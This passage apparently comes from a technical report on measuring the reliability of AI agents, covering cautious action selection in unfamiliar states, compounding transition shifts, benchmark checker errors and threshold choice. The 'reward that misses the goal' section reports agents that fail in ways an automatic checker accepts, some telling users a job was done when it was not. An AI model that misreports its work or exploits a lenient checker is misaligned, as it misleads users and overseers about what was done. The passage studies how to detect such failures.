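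A remedy is to make the agent more cautious in unfamiliar states. One network learns to imitate another that has fixed random weights, and its error u is large in states unlike those seen in training. The agent then chooses actions by their CVaR at level e^(−u), which is the mean over all outcomes when u = 0 and over roughly the worst 5% when u = 3. This cut failures by up to a factor of seven in simulated walking tasks. But the error stays low if a state looks familiar and only the consequences of acting in it have changed. And in a state that really is new, the agent can only guess at the lower tail of its returns.

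Small changes in transition probabilities can add up over a long task. If the probabilities of the next state shift by at most ε at each step, the probability of any event over H steps can shift by up to Hε. A shift of 0.0001 per step over 100 steps could therefore raise the failure rate by one percentage point, ten times the failure rate a 99.9% requirement allows. Planning for the worst case within such a range, as Lu and Yi do for estimated transition probabilities, protects either approach as long as the real change stays within that range.

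Language-model agents are sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded three times in a row fell from 61% to 56%. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

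### A reward that misses the goal

Suppose policy X succeeds in 95% of runs. Policy Y succeeds in 60%, and in another 39% it fails in a way the automatic checker accepts. Judged by reward, X succeeds in 95% of runs and Y in 99%, so both approaches choose Y, even with perfect critics.

Li and colleagues found that, on average, about 10% of failures came from agents that changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the user that the job was done. A reward based on the agent's final message would count such a false report as a success. Their check instead compares the final database with what the task required.

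Checkers also reject correct work. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in them. The models' accuracy rose on the remaining tasks. Their confidence also looked better calibrated, because a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

The best way to estimate how often the reward passes a run that actually failed is for people to inspect a random sample of the passing runs, using evidence the reward doesn't use. This is slow when the reliability target is strict. If they inspect 300 passes and find no false ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% are false, which is too weak to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

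### Gaps on one side only

A few omissions affect only one of the approaches. For example, as the two-step task showed, one policy's return distribution doesn't give the highest achievable chance of reaching c.

A success rate counts a near miss as a failure. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which gives partial credit on coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs but at least 0.4 of the credit in 83%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a success rate also ignores severity, treating a formatting error and a deleted file alike. A return distribution distinguishes the two only if the reward function scores them differently.

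A success rate also doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of threshold. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks agents by the share of tasks on which they score at least 0.75 in all three runs. Because it kept the individual scores, it could recompute the ranking at other thresholds. At 0.80 the order hardly changed, but at 0.90 about 13% of model pairs swapped places. With only the pass/fail results at 0.75, it would have had to run every agent again to check this.
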